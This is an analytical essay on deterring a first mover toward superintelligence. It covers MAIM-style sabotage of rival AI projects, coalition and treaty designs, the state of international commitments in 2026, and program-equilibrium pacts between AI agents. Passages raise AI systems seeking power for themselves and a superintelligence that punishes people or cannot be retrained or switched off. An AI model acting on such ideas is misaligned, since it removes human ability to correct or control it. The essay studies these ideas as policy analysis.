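The saboteur would climb an escalation ladder. It would begin with limited, covert interference, go on to open attacks on the project, and finally threaten things that have nothing to do with AI. Each step shows that it is serious and gives the other side another chance to stop. The proposal also includes measures to keep the stand-off stable:

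- States discuss which AI projects they would find intolerable, and revise these red lines as AI changes.
- They make clear which national security interests would lead them to disrupt a rival's AI.
- They avoid protecting their own projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation.
- They accept inspections and other checks, so that nobody has to rely on spies alone.

### When one state can act alone

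Suppose A has five followers, all states. As in the earlier example, A gains 100 if its move succeeds and loses 20 if it fails, so it holds back only if the chance of failure is above 0.83. The followers decide independently.

| | Four of the five must act | Any one of the five is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that A fails, if each acts with probability 0.8 | 0.74 | over 0.99 |
| How likely each must be to act for A to hold back | 85% | 30% |
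| Yearly chance of an attack on a harmless project, if each has a 5% chance of misjudging it | 0.003% | 23% |

A few weakly committed saboteurs can therefore deter A where a fairly committed coalition can't. But for the same reason, the chance that somebody attacks a harmless project over five years rises to 72 per cent (last row). A coalition that needs four members has a safeguard against error because one mistaken member can't do much, although the safeguard is weaker if they all rely on the same faulty intelligence.

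Solo sabotage also removes the worst problem with joint punishment, which is that followers stay out if they expect nobody else to join. As before, a follower gains 50 if someone stops A and loses 10 if it acts. A follower that expects the others to do nothing now has a good reason to act, because it can stop A by itself.

It would still prefer someone else to act and take the loss of 10. If the followers are alike and can't coordinate, each ends up facing a 20 per cent chance (10/50) that none of the others will act, which makes acting and waiting equally good. A lone follower always acts, but with two followers A fails 96 per cent of the time, with five 87 per cent, and with ten just over 83 per cent, which is no longer quite enough to deter A. So extra saboteurs strengthen deterrence only if each one stays nearly as willing to act.

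Countries stop waiting for one another to act if they all know which one will. In his December 2025 review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Oscar Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia can't otherwise compete.

A can also threaten to retaliate against any follower that sabotages it. If the saboteur would lose another 60 through retaliation, a follower that expects A to identify it would lose 70 to gain 50, so none would act alone. The threat fails if A has less than a two-in-three chance of identifying the saboteur. Anonymity therefore helps followers who want to stop a first mover, although it can also help the first mover escape punishment.

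But A may retaliate anyway and hit the wrong state. If A picked one of the five at random, the saboteur would bear only 12 of the 60 on average, and the four bystanders would bear the other 48. One state could then start a war that mostly harms others, and a wrongly accused state might fight back or call on its allies.

A coalition would still be useful here, though more for sharing the losses from retaliation than for adding force. If all five acted openly and A spread the same retaliation among them, each would lose only 22. Even if one state carried out the sabotage alone, the others could make it more willing to act by promising to share the consequences.

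### Which leaders sabotage can stop

In most of the earlier models, nobody could stop a leader with more than half of all resources. Sabotage can work against such a leader because its success depends on how fragile the leader's project is. If A has 200 units and its followers have 100 between them, the followers can't defeat A, but even the weakest may be able to ruin A's next training run. MAIM could therefore deter such a leader, provided that the leader still depends on a few exposed data centres.

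The threat of sabotage could also help when the followers are very unequal. In the example from Acemoglu and colleagues' theory, C and D would not help B remove A, because B would then dominate them. If C could disable B's project as well as A's, C would have less to fear from B once A was gone.

Hendrycks and Khoja think today's projects are fragile enough for the threat of sabotage to work. Frontier AI needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in buildings so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and effort that a developer needs for the race.

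A developer might push ahead despite the threat of sabotage. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect security to rise with the stakes, partly because a frontier project could use huge numbers of AI systems to fix its own weaknesses. If covert and digital attacks stopped working, only missile strikes would remain. Dispersing AI facilities creates a similar problem. Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

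Adding saboteurs doesn't solve the problem of secrecy. If there is a 10 per cent chance that A has a project nobody knows about, the chance of stopping A can't exceed 90 per cent, however many states try. A 90 per cent chance of failure would deter A from pursuing a gain of 100, but deterring it from pursuing a gain of 1,000 requires a 98 per cent chance. Sabotage also comes too late once A has a dangerous model that it can run on a handful of chips.

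Finally, MAIM is a strategy for states. Companies B and C can't lawfully attack A's data centres, so they depend on a government willing to do it. If A's own government sides with A, the attacker has to be a foreign government, and the attack becomes an act against another state.

### Unclear red lines

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute but not on its behalf, David Abecassis tests the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence:

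1. Nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. Others can monitor the red line.
3. They can communicate it clearly.
4. The state making the threat is believably able to carry it out.
5. It is believably willing to.
6. The threat outweighs what the other side would gain.
7. The other side responds to costs and benefits.

Abecassis considers the red line the main weakness. One example from Hendrycks is a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research, which he and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion. Abecassis replies that this is about the last point at which anyone could react, and that a state could approach it by "salami slicing", taking steps too small to justify an attack. An earlier line is hard to draw, because a model that is better at ordinary programming is probably also better at AI research. Developers can't reliably predict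 what their next model will do, and they keep finding ways to improve models after training.

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney, 2025) contrasts the threat of sabotage with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, and the victim usually knows at once who is responsible, but AI development has no equivalent event.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves rivals time to respond. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. If all other communication fails, a rival can use a first, limited act of sabotage to signal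 that the target has gone too far.

The power grid is an imperfect comparison because everyone would notice if it went down, whereas a state may not know whether its rival has automated AI research. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes this difficulty its central criticism. The escalation ladder is a better answer, because a mistake on a low rung should do less damage. But a developer could keep each of its steps too small to seem worth a response.

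Abecassis also finds the argument about inspections circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but states need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. To avoid this problem, they might have to threaten things unrelated to dangerous AI, which looks like blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence and cyber agencies already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. If spies can learn enough to make the first threats believable, states can make those threats before they have inspections.

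### Sabotage that only delays

Even successful sabotage may achieve too little. Abecassis notes that developers watch training closely and can restore an earlier version of a damaged model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In war games about superintelligence, players for the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly, but Abecassis had not seen a game in which this or anything more violent did more than slow the two sides' AI development.

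Slowing everyone down doesn't necessarily help the followers. Suppose A needs 12 more months to reach a decisive system and B needs 18. If mutual sabotage halves the speed of both, A finishes after 24 months and B after 36, so A's lead grows from 6 months to 12. If sabotage halves only A's speed, B finishes first and becomes the new danger. To preserve the balance, the saboteurs have to slow their own projects too, or be ready to sabotage whoever is next in line. Delaney thinks a China worried enough to attack American projects would probably also accept limits on its own in exchange for an American slowdown.

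The threat of delay may not deter, either. RAND analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argued in 2025 that a state which stops its own project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys. A state that loses its project either way might as well race and hope to escape sabotage. Abecassis concludes that the threat would have to extend to assets outside AI, which would make escalation more likely. But even with such high stakes, the prospect of losing a vast investment and starting a war might be enough to stop leaders, because they often avoid risks even when the average outcome favours taking them.

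Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that races regardless. Protecting a project takes resources away from research. If rivals threaten the riskiest methods most, developers have a reason to choose safer ones. And a state that fortifies its project and rejects inspections despite repeated warnings reveals its intentions, which would justify what they call "sober next steps". They doubt that any state would go ahead if it foresaw these consequences.

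Their reply makes a good case that sabotage would slow a bid for dominance. It is less convincing about a state that has already fortified its project, because someone would still have to take those next steps. By then no single follower may be strong enough to take them, so the followers would need the coalition that MAIM was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Threats against the saboteur

Wildeford and Delaney think the target of sabotage may be able to deter it. In a 2018 official review of its nuclear policy, the United States said that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might then prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could strengthen this deterrent by promising massive retaliation, fortifying its data centres and hiding its progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, but not obviously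 riskier than MAIM without clear red lines.

Others want to deter attacks on AI projects for the sake of stability. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Baum and colleagues suggested in 2022 that credible threats to retaliate for attacks on essential AI infrastructure could let rival AI powers coexist fairly peacefully. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from July, recommends that the United States commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if a state steals model weights or attacks American AI infrastructure. Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, adds the gentler option of offering rivals transparency or shared technology, so that they gain more by leaving a state's projects alone.

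Hendrycks and Khoja say that such objections judge MAIM by the wrong standard. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, so the victim has to survive and know who attacked. MAIM relies on the threat of disabling a project in advance, which works even if nobody learns who did it. This is a good answer to critics who say that MAIM lacks the features of nuclear deterrence, but a saboteur still has to worry about reprisals. Hendrycks and Khoja respond to that problem mainly by predicting that norms will change. They expect governments to accept sabotage as self-defence once they understand what superintelligence could do, just as governments came to accept a nuclear doctrine that would have sounded absurd in 1930.

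Delaney has put rough numbers on the whole chain, taking the United States as the leader:

- a 70 per cent chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence
- a 60 per cent chance that China, if it expects this, delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage
- a 60 per cent chance that the United States then backs down to avoid a world war

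Multiplying these together gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM correctly describes what will happen, and a 17 per cent chance that China sabotages American AI and the United States doesn't back down. These are one analyst's guesses, but they show how much of the danger comes from sabotage that fails to make its target back down.

### Escalation and the long run

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how a mistake might start a war. In their example, a state wrongly believes that its rival is training its most advanced system in a particular data centre, perhaps because the rival has begun to hide its work, and considers a missile strike. MAIM also requires each side to believe that the other sees advanced AI as a mortal threat and will act on that belief, and they worry that a government that hasn't understood this may cross a red line without meaning to.

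Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect deterrence to be temporary in any case. Better algorithms and chips keep reducing the hardware that a given capability needs, and sabotaging large data centres does little to stop this. Eventually a developer may not need a large data centre. The stand-off could also encourage states to build AI systems that excel at overpowering adversaries, which might make those systems more inclined to seek power for themselves. But a delay gives researchers more time to make AI safe, and an open race would raise the risk of nuclear war too. They therefore leave open whether states should try deterrence.

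Mazarr is more critical, arguing that a state that reaches superintelligence before its rivals attack could then prevent the attack, which gives it a reason to get there as fast as possible. Mazarr also argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear peace, which depended on neither side being able to disarm the other by striking first. Under MAIM, both sides stay permanently ready to launch such a strike.

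Hendrycks and Khoja accept many of these dangers but attribute them to the race for superintelligence. They argue that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would tempt states to attack even if nobody had proposed MAIM, and that a state with a weak AI programme might go straight to war if it had no hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' models. They see MAIM as a way to manage these temptations for some years, until states can move to a system with proper verification. The strength of this defence depends on what MAIM is compared with. A stand-off with agreed warnings is probably safer than one without them, but critics have since proposed another alternative, which is to make the attacks pointless.

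### Protecting projects instead

Mazarr made such a proposal, called Resilient Equilibrium, in early 2026. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, gather better intelligence on them, and keep investing so that neither falls far behind. Most importantly, they would disperse, conceal and fortify their AI infrastructure and prepare society for disruption. In April 2026, Frelinger and Mueller proposed a similar plan for withstanding a rival's breakthrough.

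Mazarr sees no need for the threat of sabotage, expecting superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no state will ever have one moment at which it can seize control. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, is similarly sceptical and cites MAIM as an example of the hype about what AI will do to deterrence. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, call MAIM a prominent example of arms control, but warn that arms control isn't ready for AI, since inspectors have no equivalent of the physical measurements that let them tell one missile from another.

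If states protect their projects as Mazarr recommends, they move from the right-hand column of the earlier table to the left. A single frightened or mistaken government can no longer do much harm, but stopping a real bid for dominance again takes several followers. The change is worthwhile if leads stay small and grow slowly. If one developer pulls far ahead, its rivals will face a well-protected leader and have to organise a coalition quickly.

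## The view that deterrence needs a binding agreement

Followers who organise in a hurry may each stay out of the coalition because they expect the others to stay out. On this view, they should agree in advance on what counts as a breach and how each of them will respond.

In the earlier example, each follower loses 10 units by joining against A. If the followers have agreed that any member who stays out pays a fine of 11, joining is the better choice whatever the others do. But somebody has to collect the fine, possibly from a state that A is also threatening, and no court can force states to pay. The League of Nations failed partly because its members didn't honour a pledge of this kind.

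A written penalty therefore deters only if members would still want to impose it after a breach.

### Four designs

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a complete treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts work towards superintelligence until it can proceed safely. Another proposal is for middle powers, states that matter economically but can't win the race themselves, and it doesn't assume that either superpower will cooperate at first.

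The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (2026) builds on MAIM and would move most frontier computing into a few sites run by an international body. Member states could shut those sites down. Manheim's *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (2026) proposes a public agreement that anyone who breaks the rules should lose more than they gained. The future superintelligence would enforce this agreement.

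| | US–China agreement | Middle-power agreement | Multi-Sovereign strategy | Manheim's pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins | The United States and China, then as many states as possible | Middle powers at first, superpowers later | Any willing states, perhaps starting in Europe | As many companies and states as possible |
| What triggers punishment | Banned training or research, or hidden chips | Crossing agreed red lines in AI research | Frontier work outside the shared sites, misuse, or refusing inspection | Treacherously breaking any widely endorsed AI agreement |
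| Punishment | Sanctions and loss of chips, then sabotage or force | Export controls, rising to full economic isolation, with force in extreme cases | Loss of AI access, then remote shutdown, then military strikes | Losing more than the breach gained |
| How others check | Chip tracking, monitored data centres, inspections and spying | A separate verification system, such as the one in the US–China draft | Constant monitoring of the shared sites | The superintelligence finds out |
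| What holds members in | Access to chips, which they lose if they leave | Trade with other members and shared losses from retaliation | Access to the best AI and less pressure to race | Fear of what the superintelligence will do |

### A coalition led by the two strongest

Scher and colleagues start with the United States and China because a pause by anyone else would achieve little. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the pause elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

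The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for runs above 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Anyone with more than 16 top-end chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

The treaty would also restrict research, because better methods reduce the computing needed for a given capability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that this amount falls by two thirds each year. At that rate, a training run small enough to need no approval could match one at the upper limit after just over four years.

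MIRI argues that a coalition can stop outsiders without every country joining, if it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. One company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors for AI, and only ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Outsiders' existing chips would wear out or become obsolete. Members would also refuse to buy outsiders' AI services and would offer supervised computing to countries that joined.

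The threat of this punishment is believable against a small outsider, because refusing to sell it chips costs the members little more than the lost sales. It is harder to believe against the United States or China. Both would be first members of the treaty's Executive Council. Inspecting a suspected site requires the council's consensus, so either country could block an inspection of itself. Russia similarly used its UN Security Council veto to protect Syria from punishment for breaking the ban on chemical weapons.

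The draft gets around the veto by letting members act alone. The United States and China would each keep their own intelligence effort and receive everything the inspectors learn. Any member with credible evidence of a breach would be allowed, but not obliged, to take what the draft calls protective actions, which range from cyberattacks to seizing chips and bombing data centres. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the attack afterwards. Between the two superpowers, this is close to MAIM with inspections, clearer red lines and advance permission to attack.

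The promise not to retaliate could still help, because in the last section's example, a follower that expected to lose 60 units to retaliation would not sabotage A alone. Bystanders might well keep the promise, but the state most likely to retaliate is the target, which has already broken the treaty and may break this promise too.

Whether China would punish an American breach may depend on what it thinks superintelligence would do. Suppose China values a restored agreement at 60, would lose 10 by attacking, and gets nothing if America succeeds. If China thinks racing is worth 30, it should attack only if it has more than a two-in-three chance of stopping the American project. If it thinks any superintelligence built now would kill everyone, racing is worth nothing, and it should attack if that chance is above one in six. The treaty's threats are therefore most believable between governments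 that share its drafters' fear of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025.

MIRI describes how the agreement could break down. A state may try to build superintelligence if it thinks it can succeed before anyone stops it. Other states would probably try sabotage, but if they have their own chips and doubt that sabotage will work, they may join the race instead. The treaty leaves the chips in existence, which shortens the time others have to respond. Scher and colleagues accept that risk so that people can keep using today's AI. They also note that monitoring AI use is harder than monitoring training. A limit on training will cover less of AI development as AI systems do more of the research themselves.

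MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares a coalition to halt superintelligence to a wartime alliance. It argues that some powerful actors will want superintelligence so much that no threat will deter them, so the coalition has to rely on denial rather than punishment, by making superintelligence impossible to build. The essay acknowledges that coalitions last only as long as the threat. This is a problem for a halt that might need to last decades, because the threat might come to seem less urgent if the halt worked.

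A state leaving the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still be attacked if it later worked towards superintelligence. But a state that wanted to leave in order to race would have little reason to give notice. Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention stronger measures that they left out of the draft, such as giving America and China switches to permanently disable each other's chips, or placing important data centres in third countries.

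### A coalition without the superpowers

The middle-power agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20 per cent of both world output and world population. The population test is harder for rich countries to meet. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have less than 10 per cent of the world's people, so they would need India or several other large developing countries to sign.

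Members would raise the penalties together as a superpower crossed successive red lines. The superpower could then predict the penalty for each step and couldn't easily single out one member for revenge. The drafters hope that trade restrictions would make membership more attractive as the coalition grew. Eventually each superpower could badly weaken the other by joining, and the last superpower outside would face isolation.

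Whether an embargo deters a superpower depends largely on how close superintelligence seems. Suppose a superpower values winning at 1,000 units, gives itself a 30 per cent chance, and loses 50 units a year to an embargo. It would accept up to six years of embargo for that chance. One critic expects American or Chinese leaders to absorb enormous losses if they think superintelligence is two to five years away. The drafters largely agree, which is why they include a right of self-defence, but they also think an embargo could slow the superpowers while middle powers prepare their militaries.

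The same critic objects that the United States could induce members to leave one at a time. Suppose an embargo needs eight of ten members to work, each loses 4 by taking part, and each gains 50 if it succeeds. Two members can leave without any inducement, because the embargo works without them and they save 4. The other eight are all needed, so the United States would have to offer one of them more than 46 to leave. The embargo would then fail, and the remaining seven would give up without an offer because each would save 4. A rumour that one member had accepted could have the same effect.

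The drafters say they didn't have time to deal with this in their first version, and suggest very heavy penalties for members that defect. In the example, a penalty of 5 would stop even a member that expected the embargo to fail from defecting, unless the United States offered it something. But the remaining members would have to impose the penalty, and a coalition whose embargo has just failed would struggle to impose another on a state under American protection.

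Their other reply is that members must be deeply convinced of the danger. A government is hard to bribe if it thinks losing its independence is the best it can expect from an American superintelligence. This is the better reply, and it would keep the eight members the embargo needs in the coalition. But it gives the two spare members no reason to stay, and a government that thinks the coalition is failing may decide that its best remaining chance is an early deal with the winner.

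### The Vassal's Wager

AI Scenarios calls that choice the Vassal's Wager. A weaker state allies with the superpower it expects to win and hopes that the superpower will respect its sovereignty after winning. This is bandwagoning with a severe commitment problem, because the weaker state could do nothing if the superpower later broke its word.

The wager succeeds only if the patron reaches superintelligence first, keeps control of it, avoids a devastating war and then leaves the state alone. If the state puts the first three chances at 50, 80 and 80 per cent, the patron has a 32 per cent chance of success. If the state also sees only an even chance that a successful patron will leave it alone, the wager has a 16 per cent chance of success. Suppose that the state would lose all the patron's goodwill by joining a coalition, and that the coalition can't succeed without the state. The state should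 then join if the coalition has more than a 16 per cent chance of stopping the race. But if the coalition could succeed without it, the state can take the wager and still benefit from the others' efforts.

Chatham House is more sympathetic to states that side with a superpower. These states get advanced AI quickly without paying to develop it, which can be the most rational option for a state with an acute security threat or little technical capacity. The United Arab Emirates, for example, depends on American technology but is a valued partner rather than a vassal. Junior partners still have few options if the superpower's priorities change. The two accounts differ mostly in what they expect of AI, since siding with a superpower is reasonable while it still needs partners, and AI Scenarios describes one whose AI has ended that need.

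### An off-switch that a minority can use

The Multi-Sovereign strategy would make it easy to punish a state that breaches the agreement. An international body, modelled at first on the European Coal and Steel Community, would run the best AI systems and most of the chips. It could respond to a minor breach by withdrawing a state's access to its most advanced models, and to a serious one by cutting the state's computing power. Separately, member states would hold remote off-switches for the data centres, and perhaps 30 per cent of the states, acting together, could use them. The data centres would be far from cities so that, as a last resort, a single state could bomb them.

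Requiring only a minority makes the threat much more reliable. Suppose there are ten members and each decides independently.

| | Three of ten can shut a site down | Six of ten must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of stopping a dangerous project, if each member is 50% likely to act | 95% | 38% |
| Chance of stopping a harmless one, if each is 10% likely to misjudge it | 7% | about 0.01% |

False alarms matter less than under MAIM, because the members can turn a data centre back on. Switching it off also does them little harm beyond the loss of its AI services, so they would probably still be willing to do it after a breach. The host country could seize the site, though, and the switches would then have to keep working on hardware that the host's engineers could examine and alter.

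The larger difficulty is setting up the body. The strategy's author suggests that France, Britain or the European Union could start it and press the superpowers to join. They would warn of escalation that would begin with trade restrictions and could end with missile strikes on data centres. Before the body exists, punishment is therefore as dangerous as in MAIM, and the punisher is weaker than its target. France would have to decide whether stopping an American project was worth the risk of war with the United States. The author thinks France is unlikely to begin before AI does much of AI research, and is unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm.

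### Leaving the punishment to the AI

Manheim's proposal doesn't depend on whether coalition members would punish a breach, because the superintelligence itself could do so. If people widely agree in public that treachery is unacceptable, a superintelligence that shares human values should learn of the agreement, probably from its training data. It could then refuse to reward the people who broke their word to build it, or punish them. It could presumably do this without losing much, so the threat from an AI with those values would remain believable after the breach.

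To be deterred, a first mover has to think punishment is likely. With the earlier stakes, a gain of 100 against a loss of 20, it would still have to believe the chance of punishment was more than 83 per cent. If the AI took 100 from it instead, an even chance would be enough.

Manheim concedes that an AI aligned only with its makers might ignore the pledge, but argues that building such a system would be self-defeating because nobody could trust it. A developer bent on control may disagree, and would probably train its system for obedience above all, so the pledge is weakest against the developer that the others most need to deter. The pledge could still influence a company that sincerely wants its AI to be fair but is tempted to cheat because it trusts itself more than its rivals. Manheim presents the pledge as a support for other agreements and doesn't expect it to be enough on its own.

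### Bargaining with the likely winner

Forethought proposes that middle powers help the leader instead of joining a coalition against it. It expects an American superintelligence by default and thinks the United States might then produce 99 per cent of the world's output. Until then, it argues, America needs its allies to stay ahead of China. In return for their help, they should insist on access to frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces.

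Middle powers would need an alternative in case America refused, and the only one Forethought sees is China. They would threaten to sell their chips and chip-making equipment to China instead. They could also build data centres for American AI companies, invest heavily in those companies, and keep nuclear forces that could survive an attack. Later they might demand kill switches on American data centres, to use if America cut them off.

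These threats look easier to carry out than an embargo. A country that sells its chips to China still gets paid, though it may lose American protection. Allies that have already lost access to American AI give up little more by destroying the data centres that run it, unless America retaliates. But threatening to withhold chips works only against a leader that still needs more of them, and so few countries make them that America could bargain with each separately.

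The plan also depends on rivalry between the superpowers. If America and China reached the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, middle powers could no longer exploit that rivalry, although both superpowers would still need Taiwan's chip factories and Dutch lithography machines.

Forethought proposes that if this leverage seems likely to run out, middle powers should use it to demand a superintelligence that refuses to help America attack other states or interfere with their sovereignty. America could still outgrow everyone economically. If such a restriction worked, it would solve the commitment problem in the Vassal's Wager.

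America would be bound only if it could not retrain, switch off or replace the system, even by force. Forethought admits that Americans might think it insane to give an AI so much power permanently. Other states would also find it hard to verify that America was bound. Besides inspecting the training, they would have to judge whether people and other AI systems could ever overpower this one, which Forethought compares to predicting who would win a civil war. Forethought expects any such transfer of power to be gradual, and advises middle powers to start asking now for smaller things, such as military AI that obeys international law.

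### What existed by December 2026

No agreement in force resembled any of these designs. The closest thing to an international text was the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states (including France, Britain, Japan and Canada) and nine companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) among the signatories. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports six states and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions.

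The signatories promised common methods for evaluating frontier models, protected channels for whistleblowers, and faster sharing of information about serious incidents. Developers agreed to build ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use, and to support outside evaluation where appropriate. The declaration contains no penalty for breaking these promises. According to Stanciuc, the French safety group CeSIA complained that it had no means of enforcement. The declaration's warning system might still help signatories notice a dangerous development in time, which is one of the conditions for deterrence.

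Other appeals asked for more but were not binding. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. In September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

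None of these appeals sets a penalty. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) comes closest, proposing that governments be able to block risky training runs and that there be a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next. An American law like this could restrain every company on American soil, but it wouldn't bind China. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but this doesn't commit anyone else.

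In October, the Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) also argued that a new voluntary accord in the AI industry would need binding enforcement or federal oversight to work.

Voluntary declarations could still lead to a binding agreement. Scher and colleagues outline a path that begins with a joint American and Chinese declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two countries would later notify each other before large training runs, and then negotiate binding limits. The Paris declaration partly resembles the first step, but neither the United States nor China signed it.

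## The view that AI agents could commit to joint punishment

Even governments that have signed a treaty may prefer to submit once A's move has succeeded, because punishing A may no longer prevent anything and may provoke it to do worse. Some theorists think AI agents could make more believable threats, because a developer could write an agent's future response into its code and let others read the code.

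### When expectations are enough

Suppose A has two followers, B and C, and both must act to stop A. The table shows B's payoff once A has moved, in two cases. C faces the same choice.

| | C punishes | C submits |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1: B punishes | 3 | −1 |
| Case 1: B submits | 0 | 0 |
| Case 2: B punishes | −1 | −2 |
| Case 2: B submits | 0 | 0 |

In case 1, B should punish if it thinks C is more than 25 per cent likely to do so. This is another stag hunt, so the followers don't need to bind themselves. A public plan or a few joint exercises might be enough.

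In case 2, B does better by submitting whether or not C punishes A, perhaps because A can now hurt anyone who resists. Trusting C doesn't help, because even if B were certain that C would punish A, B would still get 0 by submitting and −1 by punishing.

Yet both followers, B and C, would gain by committing in advance to punish A together. Suppose each has 5 units if A holds back. Compared with holding back, A gains 10 units if they submit and loses 5 if they both punish. A therefore holds back if it thinks the chance of joint punishment is above two thirds. If A expects B and C to act independently, it must think each is at least 82 per cent likely to punish before it will hold back. If they could bind themselves to punish and show A that they had done so, they would keep their 5 units each and never have to carry out the threat.

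B shouldn't bind itself alone, because it would get −2 if C then submitted. It needs a conditional commitment, a promise to punish only if C has made the same promise. People usually rely on contracts and courts to make such promises binding. Computer programs might be able to do this by reading each other's code.

### Pacts between programs

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, applied this idea to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. Both can safely submit this one:

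```
if the other program is identical to this one: cooperate
otherwise: defect
```

Two copies of the program cooperate with each other. A player that submits any other program faces defection, so it can't gain by switching. Tennenholtz called such a stable set of programs a program equilibrium.

Tennenholtz also proved a result for any number of players, in which the programs name a punishment for each possible cheat. For A, B and C, the pact would look roughly like this:

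```
if all three programs are identical: keep the peace
if exactly one program differs: punish its owner
```

Such pacts can support any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if all the others acted together against it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the punishment is to defect, which a selfish player wants to do anyway. But in the general result, players carry out the punishment even when it hurts them, as case 2 requires.

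They do so because, in the theorem, players can't change their decisions after submitting their programs. The theorem assumes that players can read the programs, that every program reaches a decision, and that the programs determine what the players do. It also considers only one player switching programs at a time. If A switches programs and bribes C to switch too, the theorem doesn't show that B can stop them.

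In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) gave players a wider choice of commitment devices, such as programs, contracts or lawyers with known habits. They proved that, with two players, voluntary commitments can support every feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it can guarantee itself. They also explained how to extend the result to more players if the punishers can coordinate their actions.

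Each commitment device has to respond to the other device rather than to the action that device produces, or the commitments may contradict each other. For example, if two shops each promise to charge $50 less than the other, no pair of prices satisfies both promises. Two agents that each promise to retaliate slightly harder than the other would have the same problem.

This theorem does not assure followers of a good deal, because bad deals can be as stable as good ones. In one of Kalai and colleagues' games, each player can guarantee itself 2 units, and commitments can support any split from 2 and 8 to 8 and 2. The players still have to agree on a split. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts, who have a deal only if they sign the same contract.

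Conditional commitments could also reduce buck-passing. Suppose any two of three followers, B, C and D, can stop A, and each follower that joins the pact gives up 1 of its 5 units. If B and C will sign regardless, D prefers to stay out and keep all 5. But if the pact takes effect only when all three sign, D's refusal lets A move and leaves D with nothing, so D signs. However, B and C might make a smaller pact after D refuses, since 4 units each is better than nothing. If D expects this, it stays out.

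### Partners with different code

Independent developers won't have identical programs. As *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, two copies of the matching program defect against each other if they differ by even an added comment. In a pact between A, B and C, this sensitivity could make two developers punish the third for a harmless edit to its code.

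*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes agents that use proofs, instead of matching programs, to decide whether to cooperate. They can cooperate with programs that differ from their own, and they never cooperate with one that defects. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, describe a simple version that cooperates only if it finds a proof, within a maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it.

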